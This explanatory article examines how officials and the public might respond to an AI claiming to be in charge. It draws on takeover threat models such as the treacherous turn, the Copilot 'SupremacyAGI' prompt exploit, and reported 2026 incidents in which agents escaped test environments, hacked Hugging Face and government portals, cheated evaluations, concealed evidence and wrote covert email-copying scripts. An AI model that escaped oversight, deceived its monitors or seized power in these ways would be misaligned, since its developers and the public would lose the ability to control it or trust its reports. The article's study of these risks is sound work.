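# How governments and the public would respond to a rogue AI that claims to be in charge

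## What does it mean for an AI to be out of control, or in charge?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers and users and escapes their control. Science fiction has long depicted such systems seizing power and announcing it, and in the 2020s governments, research institutes and AI companies began to treat less dramatic versions as a practical risk. No AI system has ever taken over a country, a government or an army. Predictions of how officials and the public would respond to a takeover therefore rest on a series of real but much smaller incidents in 2026, a few rehearsals of a larger crisis, and a good deal of argument.

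### Basic terms

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program that developers train on large amounts of data. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model on suitable computers. Switching off one computer therefore does not stop copies running elsewhere. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models afterwards.

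Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an AI agent takes actions through software or machines and can work through many steps without a person approving each one. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) describes agents as AI tools that can act on their own and might supplement or replace human workers.

Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has publicly demonstrated one. A rogue AI need not be superintelligent, because even a mediocre agent could count as rogue if it had passwords it shouldn't have.

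Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides the real issues. The objection is fair if the word implies rebellion or malice. It has less force here, where the word describes what a system does and whether people can stop it, and leaves open whether the system has anything like a motive.

### Three definitions of loss of control

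A rogue AI causes a loss of control, and experts disagree over where loss of control begins. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate both outside human control and in ways that developers or users did not intend. The rogue AI is whichever system is responsible for the event.

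*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. The panel counts control as lost whenever people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. Unlike Vermeer's definition, this one does not require the system to do anything unintended. It would include an AI that runs a national power grid exactly as its builders meant it to, but that nobody can any longer switch off.

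The word "reliably" also makes the definition cover many minor incidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, whose wording is close to the panel's, loss of control may already include an AI that cheats on a test, or a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by a large group of experts, instead requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the database case because regaining control was simple. An official who hears that a company has "lost control" of its AI could be hearing about a problem that engineers can fix in an afternoon or one that is irreversible.

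Stix and her colleagues work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They sorted cases by degree instead of looking for one boundary. They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and kept the passages that gave a detailed causal story or argument leading to an outcome. Of these, 40 met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the cost of the damage. They matched six of those scenarios to existing estimates and made rough calculations for the other six. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics and two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others concern war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

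The team compared these scenarios on two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This includes both preventing further unintended actions by the AI and halting any process it has already set off. The team compares interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

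From this they derive three degrees:

| Degree | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can still contain, though perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent events, such as human extinction |

The $1.4 billion line comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that sum for inflation. They score each scenario from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion), which puts the line at 62. The cheapest of their 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion and scores 71. Every concrete scenario they found would therefore cost far more than a wiped database, and the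 literature they surveyed contains little about the minor cases that organisations meet.

The method used by Stix and colleagues has a weakness that matters for an AI claiming power. They had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, and any scenario rated more severe is also rated more persistent. An AI that held on to power while doing little visible damage should score low on severity and very high on persistence, but the method can't produce that combination. Stix and colleagues also exclude human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer run their own affairs, because they consider it too uncertain to assess.

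### What "in charge" would require

Being out of control is different from being in charge, since an agent loose on the internet may be beyond anyone's reach and still govern nothing. An AI's statement that it is in charge implies that the AI speaks for itself, that it controls something that matters, and that nobody can remove it. Any of these three claims can be true while the others are false.

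An AI speaks for itself when no person is scripting or directing it. Suppose a criminal gang broke into an electricity company and issued its demands while posing as an AI, to frighten the public and hide its involvement. The gang would control the electricity, but no AI would be in charge. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants in a RAND rehearsal of a global cyberattack favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

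Sources disagree about whether the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing their own goals. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that AI agents never speak for themselves, because real agency is the capacity to originate one's own goals. On this view, the agents were carrying an assigned task to excess. The UN panel, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, holds that they pursued a goal their developers had not assigned, which was to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence. A government in a crisis could leave this disagreement unsettled, but it would need to know whether anyone could stop the AI. In the Hugging Face case, no human was directing the individual steps.

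Control over something that matters is the easiest thing for an AI to claim falsely. In February 2024, users of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot found that a prompt addressing it as "SupremacyAGI" led it to declare that it had taken over the world's networks and devices and to demand worship. The news site Futurism reported the exchanges, and Microsoft called the prompt an exploit. Copilot had not taken over anything, and it was not speaking for itself either, because the users had in effect told it what to say.

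An AI can exceed its authority and still be removed. In 10 of 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The episode is weak evidence about agents in ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately given these agents internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards were off.

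The same op-ed adds a time limit that the formal definitions leave out. By its standard, control is lost when the responsible people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions within the time the operation allows. A system that engineers could remove in a week is, for practical purposes, impossible to remove if it can do its damage in an hour. Conversely, an open-weight model with copies on thousands of private computers may be impossible to eradicate and still control nothing important.

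### The scene in fiction, and its effect on officials

All three claims are true in the classic version of the scene, which comes from D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, filmed by Joseph Sargent in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In the film, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear arsenal and seals the machine inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the humans restore it. Colossus then addresses the world as "the voice of world control" and offers a choice between peace under its rule and death.

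The characters in the story face little of the uncertainty that real officials would. They know the AI is the one speaking because they built it, they have seen it launch missiles, and they know they cannot reach it because they designed it that way.

There is good evidence that films of this kind have reached American presidents. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager accidentally dials into a military computer and nearly sets off a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of American cyber conflict, Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. At a White House meeting the following week, Reagan recounted the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. On 17 September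 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which warned that government computer and telecommunications systems were highly susceptible to unauthorised access and gave the National Security Agency a leading role in securing them.

The directive does not mention the film, and Kaplan's reconstruction of how one led to the other was published more than thirty years later. Hollywood does not deserve all the credit, because Kaplan also reports that the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had been warning about the weakness of networked computers since 1967. Ware's papers had not reached the President, but his concern did through the film.

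Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Associated Press quoted Reed as saying that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. This is a modest claim about the film's influence. The White House had called in the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened, and Reed also described Biden's reaction to AI-made fake images of himself and to voice cloning.

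In both cases the film seems to have increased a President's interest in a subject that specialists were already raising. The policies that followed were more ordinary than the films' plots. Reagan's directive dealt with people breaking into computers. Biden's order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It listed evasion of human control among the dangers such models might pose, but contained no instructions for what to do if a model succeeded in evading it.

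### What agents can do in late 2026

Present-day agents can use email, browse the web, write code and work with other software with limited human intervention, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*. A UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, which could allow it to do work that takes a person days or weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Agents have also broken into outside companies' systems during security tests, and in the Hugging Face breach they tried to hide what they had done. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never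 ran them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, though the count partly depends on how closely people are looking. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that such events had so far occurred in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets. None of the incidents described here gave an agent control of weapons or a power grid.

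## Would a rogue AI announce itself, and could officials check the claim?

According to the best-known argument about how a dangerous AI would behave, it would keep quiet until nobody could stop it. If so, officials would have no genuine claim to check until it was too late, and any earlier message claiming to be from a rogue AI would probably come from someone else. But the argument has gaps, and an AI might have reasons to announce itself before it had won.

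### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence*, presents the argument as a story. Driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as their software gets smarter, and people conclude that a smarter AI is a safer one. A research team then tests a far more general AI in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the outside world. The AI behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the team lets it out, and disaster follows.

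In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains that an AI whose goals its operators would dislike does better by seeming friendly while they can still shut it down or change its goals. Once it is capable enough to resist them, it gains nothing from pretending.

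*Superintelligence 8*, a summary of Bostrom's book for an online reading group, also lists his phases of an AI takeover. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself, until it does most of that work. Then, in a covert phase, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if necessary. In the overt phase it carries out the plan, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. None of these phases requires a public statement, and an AI that could do as it liked would not need anyone to know it was in charge.

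### How well the argument holds up

The argument assumes an AI that has its own goals, keeps them from one task to the next and understands that its operators would object. That is a lot to assume about present systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to cheat on an evaluation, which does not require a years-long plan.

The AI must also be good at hiding. *Treacherous Turn* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because lies quickly become complicated. Some writers call his scenario the "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad aims would fail at deception and expose itself while people could still stop it.

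In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents coordinated their hacking and tried to conceal it from people, according to Mediapool's *Защо все повече експерти се опасяват, че изкуственият интелект ще поеме контрола*, a Bulgarian news report. But they left behind tens of thousands of messages to one another and detailed logs of their reasoning. This gives some support to both Bostrom, who would expect the agents to hide, and Goertzel, who would expect them to do it badly. The case can't settle the dispute, because investigators can only study deceptions that somebody has noticed. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an independent investigation of the attack, judged that it went more than halfway towards a full AI takeover. She was not sure that people would get such a clear warning again before it was too late.

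Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its makers to give a similar goal to the next system. It might also malfunction on purpose in some reassuring way, so that engineers would think they had learned something and trust its successor more. By extension, a clumsy announcement of world domination could be part of a plan. These exceptions make the theory hard to test, since both good and bad behaviour are compatible with it.

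*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing a human to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant facing a mouse. If Davis is right, an AI could become very intelligent without being able to safely stop pretending to be cooperative. It might be able to do serious damage for a long time but be unable to win, and talking to people could then be useful.

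### Why an AI might speak anyway

An AI that had already taken control could announce it at little risk. It might do so because it still needed people to run power stations and repair machines, and they would have to know whose orders to follow. Officials would gain little from checking such a claim, except that they could avoid a fight they had no chance of winning.

A rogue AI that was too weak to win might reveal itself to negotiate. If it expected its developer to find or replace it, it would gain less from hiding and have less to lose by making an offer or a threat. Whether or not officials could bargain with it, they should expect it to exaggerate, because claiming to be in charge would give it a stronger opening position than admitting that it could damage only one network and was about to be deleted.

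An AI might also announce itself to recruit human helpers. *Superintelligence 8* lists social manipulation among the abilities that would matter most in a takeover, partly because it could win the AI support. But an AI with money could pose as an employer and hire people who do not know whom they are helping. An open appeal makes sense only if the AI expects to gain more from sympathisers, or from soldiers and officials who change sides, than it loses by alerting everybody else.

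Finally, the AI could misjudge its position, because it would have to predict how governments would respond to something that has never happened. Governments also find this hard to predict.

In the last three cases, the AI is not in charge when it claims to be. So even if officials proved that a rogue AI had sent the message, they would still not know whether to believe it.

### Other sources of the message

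Most messages claiming to come from a rogue AI would come from people. A hoaxer could write one in a minute without special access. A criminal gang could pose as an AI so that police investigate a software developer instead of the gang. A hostile state would have an even stronger reason to pose as one, because a government that blames an AI will not retaliate against the state. Participants in RAND's rehearsal of a cyberattack disagreed over whom to blame even without anyone impersonating an AI.

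People could also use AI to take real control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group might use AI systems with strong hacking skills to seize a state's military robots and autonomous weapons. A fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since a few battalions have carried out successful coups by keeping other units from intervening. The group could hide its role and let the public think no human was giving orders. Officials might then correctly trace the hacking to an AI but wrongly conclude that the AI was in charge.

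A message may also have no intention behind it. The best example is Microsoft's Copilot calling itself SupremacyAGI. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona* reproduces the prompt, in which the user asks to keep calling the chatbot Copilot, says they dislike its new name and complains of being legally required to worship it. Copilot continued the story, citing a "Supremacy Act of 2024" that made worship compulsory, in replies quoted in Giant Freakin Robot's *Microsoft AI Has Godlike Alternate Personality According To Users*. TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship it* reports that the prompt had been circulating on Reddit for at least a month.

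The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’* (2024) reports that Microsoft called the SupremacyAGI prompt an exploit, said it had added precautions, and was investigating. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reports Microsoft's explanation that the disturbing replies users had posted came from a small number of prompts written to get around its safety systems. That explanation fits the SupremacyAGI prompt but fits other cases less well. Colin Fraser, a data scientist whom Copilot had told that he might have nothing to live for, denied using any trick.

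In the coverage, the public seemed more amused and annoyed than panicked. In IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells*, the reporter tried Copilot and got nothing like the replies others had posted. A commenter in the forum thread *Microsoft’s AI, Copilot now has a new alter ego called SupremacyAGI* asked whether people were simply shocked that an algorithm had done what they told it to. But some users did not find it funny, and an AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024), lists psychological distress among the harms.

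Copilot's claim was easy to dismiss because the prompt was public and the world's devices were working normally. A modern agent with an email account could act out the same story in messages to officials. An official who received one would not see the prompt that led to it, and might have no quick way to find out what it was.

### What evidence could support the claim

The wording of the message would be poor evidence for its claim, since any impostor can have a chatbot write it, and so would its tone. The agents in the Hugging Face attack greeted their successes with excited exclamations, but Mediapool explains that their developer had trained them to work as cooperating hackers and programmers, and they imitated the comments in their training data.

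A demonstration on request would be more useful. Officials could ask the sender to switch off the lights in one empty government building at 2:07 p.m. and turn them back on two minutes later. The officials should choose the building and time, and give short notice, so that the sender can't prepare a trick in advance or take credit for an accidental power cut. Success would show that the sender controls the lights in that building, but not that it is an AI or that it controls anything else.

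Technical traces could help identify the sender. Investigators can follow the commands back through the network, look for whoever rented the computers, and check whether anyone copied model weights from a developer's servers. If they suspect a particular model, its developer can ask the sender unusual questions and compare the answers with those from its own copy. A close match would suggest that the model is answering, but a person running stolen weights would produce the same match. Further training could also make a genuine copy answer differently.

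The hardest thing to establish is that no person is directing the AI. Investigators can find evidence of a human operator, such as a payment or a login, but if they find none, there may still be an operator who was careful. The developer's own logs are the best source, because they can include the instructions an agent received, the actions it took and the reasoning it wrote down. But a copy on somebody else's computer leaves no logs with the developer, and an agent with enough access could alter the ones that exist. Reading logs also takes time, and a sender with an ultimatum might give officials only hours. Cotra went through tens of thousands of messages and reasoning records, and Mediapool reports that researchers were only beginning to understand the significance of the attack weeks after it became public.

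### How much a test is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a demonstration should move an official. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 1 such message in 100,000 is true, meaning that an AI acting on its own really has the power it claims. Suppose also that a real AI passes a test 90% of the time, while an impostor passes 0.1% of the time. The probability that the claim is true after one pass is then:

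(0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9%

The test looks excellent, since a real AI is 900 times as likely to pass it as an impostor. The claim is still probably false, because there are so many more impostors to begin with. It is easier to see this by counting messages:

| Out of 100,000 messages | From a real AI | From impostors | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
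| Before any test | 1 | 99,999 | 0.001% |
| Passed one test | 0.9 | about 100 | about 0.9% |
| Passed two independent tests | 0.81 | about 0.1 | about 89% |
| Passed two tests that the same impostors can pass | 0.81 | about 100 | about 0.8% |

Passing two tests is nearly conclusive only if the tests are independent, so that an impostor who passes one is no more likely than any other impostor to pass the next. Real impostors differ greatly in what they can do. The 0.1% pass rate could describe a population in which nearly everyone is a hoaxer who always fails, and about 100 messages come from states or gangs with real access who always pass. The first test then eliminates all the hoaxers, and the second eliminates no one else, because a state that can switch off one building can switch off another. A second pass even slightly lowers the probability that the sender is the real AI, since the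 real AI sometimes fails and, in this example, the state never does.

A second test is therefore worth running only if a well-equipped impostor would probably fail it. Another power cut would not meet that standard. Comparing the claimant with the developer's copy of the model would be better, unless the state has stolen the weights.

The starting probability matters as much as the tests. If a developer had just reported that one of its agents had escaped, officials might reasonably start from 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000. Passing a single test would then raise the probability to about 90%. Officials could therefore learn more from calling the leading developers than from an elaborate demonstration.

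### The costs of the two errors

The US military came close to acting on a false AI-generated claim in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that accused a Chinese ship in the Middle East of carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". An analyst had given a chatbot a mix of classified intercepts and public information, including details of the ship's manifest, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to write up the result. Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials looked at where the claim had come from.

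The chatbot had not claimed to be in charge of anything, and the account rests on unnamed sources. Still, the error spread from one analyst through a military organisation because the report looked like any other. A false takeover claim would look stranger and probably attract more scrutiny, but it could also do more harm. Officials who believed it might shut down networks that hospitals depend on, attack the wrong country or hand authority to a criminal. Even general warnings can be costly. Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* reports that growing alarm about AI sent stocks falling in September 2026, when nobody had claimed a takeover was under way.

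Dismissing a true claim would waste the time people still had to act. The same article quotes Donald Trump calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and comparing it with global warming and the investigations into his links with Russia. He was answering general warnings, and he might react differently if the power grid failed. But an adviser who brought him a real claim would have to contradict his public position with evidence that would be incomplete at first. False alarms like SupremacyAGI make that conversation harder, because officials learn from them to treat such messages as jokes.

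Officials can take precautions before deciding whether they believe the message. After one passed test in the illustrative example, the odds are about 111 to 1 against the claim. A precaution is still worth taking if the harm it would prevent is more than 111 times the harm it would do if taken needlessly. Disconnecting the affected building, preserving the logs and moving sensitive conversations off the network would probably meet that standard, since each does little harm and is easy to undo, but bombing a data centre in another country would not.

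## How did governments react when AI agents broke out in 2026?

In the best-documented AI breakouts of 2026, governments had to respond to agents that had broken into other people's computers, including government ones. None of these agents claimed to be in charge, so no official had to decide whether to believe one. The breakouts are the best real evidence of how officials behave when an AI gets loose, although most had ended weeks before officials responded.

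### Four breakouts

The largest breakout began inside OpenAI, which was testing whether its models could turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and reached the public internet on 9 July, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). From 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, looking for material that would raise their test scores. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

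Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. On 16 July it made the breach public and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer. The programmer Simon Willison describes what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July OpenAI found that agents had broken into its own systems, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already done. OpenAI realised only after making this request that its own agents were the attackers, and it announced this the next day.

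A smaller breakout had already happened in Australia on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines got into a portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened public and private files. OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Australian officials said that the agent had not reached anyone's personal data and that the portal does not handle individual medical records or payments. But the agent wrote files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026).

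On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. In each case the models had internet access by mistake. Hindustan Times reports that one model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. A third tried to abort but failed, then read a user's personal information.

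In the last case, the UK AI Security Institute itself tested agents with live internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Hindustan Times, the models tended to use social engineering (manipulating people) to get results.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the government knew | When the public knew | First known official act |
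|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19–20 July | By 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Inquiries by a US senator and California in September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | By late September | Australian forensic investigation, under way by 30 September |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July; fourth case in September | A US inquiry covering several AI companies, confirmed on 30 September |
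| UK AI Security Institute's test | July | The institute ran the test itself | 28 July | August | The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour |

### Why the news came late

Officials knew immediately only in the British case, because a government body was running the test and watching the machines. In the other cases, they depended on someone telling them. In the Medicare case, the government whose portal was breached learned of the intrusion after 84 days. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and another 30 to tell the government, which apparently had not detected the agent on its own.

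OpenAI may have missed chances to prevent the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company missed or ignored warnings for six weeks. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore can't be used to judge whether OpenAI should have acted in June.

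Outsiders also learned only gradually how many incidents there had been. On 28 July, OpenAI said its review had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. On 25 September, it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC, lists the agencies as including the Census Bureau, the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises financial markets. OpenAI said the government data in these cases was already public, although agents had reposted some of it on another site.

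By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, a job it expected to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Later that month it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover them. California's complaint says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly reporting 27 incidents. The larger figure counts the company's own reports of losing control, not confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

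The rules left much of the reporting of incidents to the companies. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting some incidents. But those deadlines did not cover an earlier case involving a German wiki, according to Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote its own framework in September. According to Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company now publishes reports of misbehaviour even before it has fixed the cause, whereas it previously waited to collect several cases.

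The November disclosure suggests that this helped. OpenAI reported the email-copying scripts a few weeks after an agent wrote them, a much shorter delay than in the Medicare case, though there was no outside victim to notify. It admitted that it did not know the cause, but its best guess was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Publication can also depend on the victims, because OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether and when to make its case public. Several have asked for confidentiality, which is reasonable for an organisation that still has a security hole to fix. But this means a government could know about an intrusion into its own systems and say nothing, so officials may have reacted sooner than the public timeline suggests.

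### What governments did

The US government's response was mixed. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In mid-September, Donald Trump rejected calls for AI guardrails and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. Yet on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He also agreed to an AI incident channel with China and, in October, chose someone to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

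On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry had reportedly begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, which would make it too early to be a reaction to the summer's breakouts. Some other measures also came too early. Trump's Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of AI models by the National Security Agency, dates from 2 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). India's central bank published draft rules on overriding and switching off AI models on 24 June, before anyone outside OpenAI's test environment had heard of its agents.

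Congress moved slowly. On the day of the accord, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, published Amos Toh's guide *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), which argues that the government must examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Two months later, experts at a Washington event were still discussing what the next Congress might do, according to Keith's *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (2026). The panel included OpenAI, which had by then asked governments to impose security requirements on companies like itself. OpenAI's policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. On 20 October, the company also told California's governor that it would support requiring effective shutdown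 controls and annual independent audits.

Australia responded more as a government would to any serious computer intrusion. It opened a forensic investigation to establish what the agent had done, and a hearing followed on 6 October, 26 days after OpenAI's notification. In September, the leaders of Finland and Norway announced a declaration calling for international standards and compulsory testing before release. They want the law to keep models that fail safety and control tests off the market. The declaration does not create such a law, which would do more than the White House Accord.

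California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety and of creating a public nuisance, which California law defines as a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta had also reported that their models broke into real systems during testing. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

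The fines would be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. The trial must establish the number of violations, which could be far higher, but the court order and the loss of profits threaten the company more.

The state's investigation also shows how hard it can be for a government to get facts from a developer. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent with the attorney general's office. A court can take months to resolve that disagreement, but in an emergency officials would need the developer's logs within hours, and the developer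 might be deciding what to hand over with a future lawsuit in mind.

### The developers' pauses

While officials investigated, the companies decided which systems to stop. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote at the end of the month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model found a way to reach the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents these as the company's own decisions, made when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

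In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the model reached an outside chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. It should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were confused about whether to stop it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI has since built a faster shutdown system, but most of the delay came from people deciding what to do. By comparison, the British institute stopped its test in under an hour. Its decision may have been easier because the test was its own and it had no valuable training run to lose.

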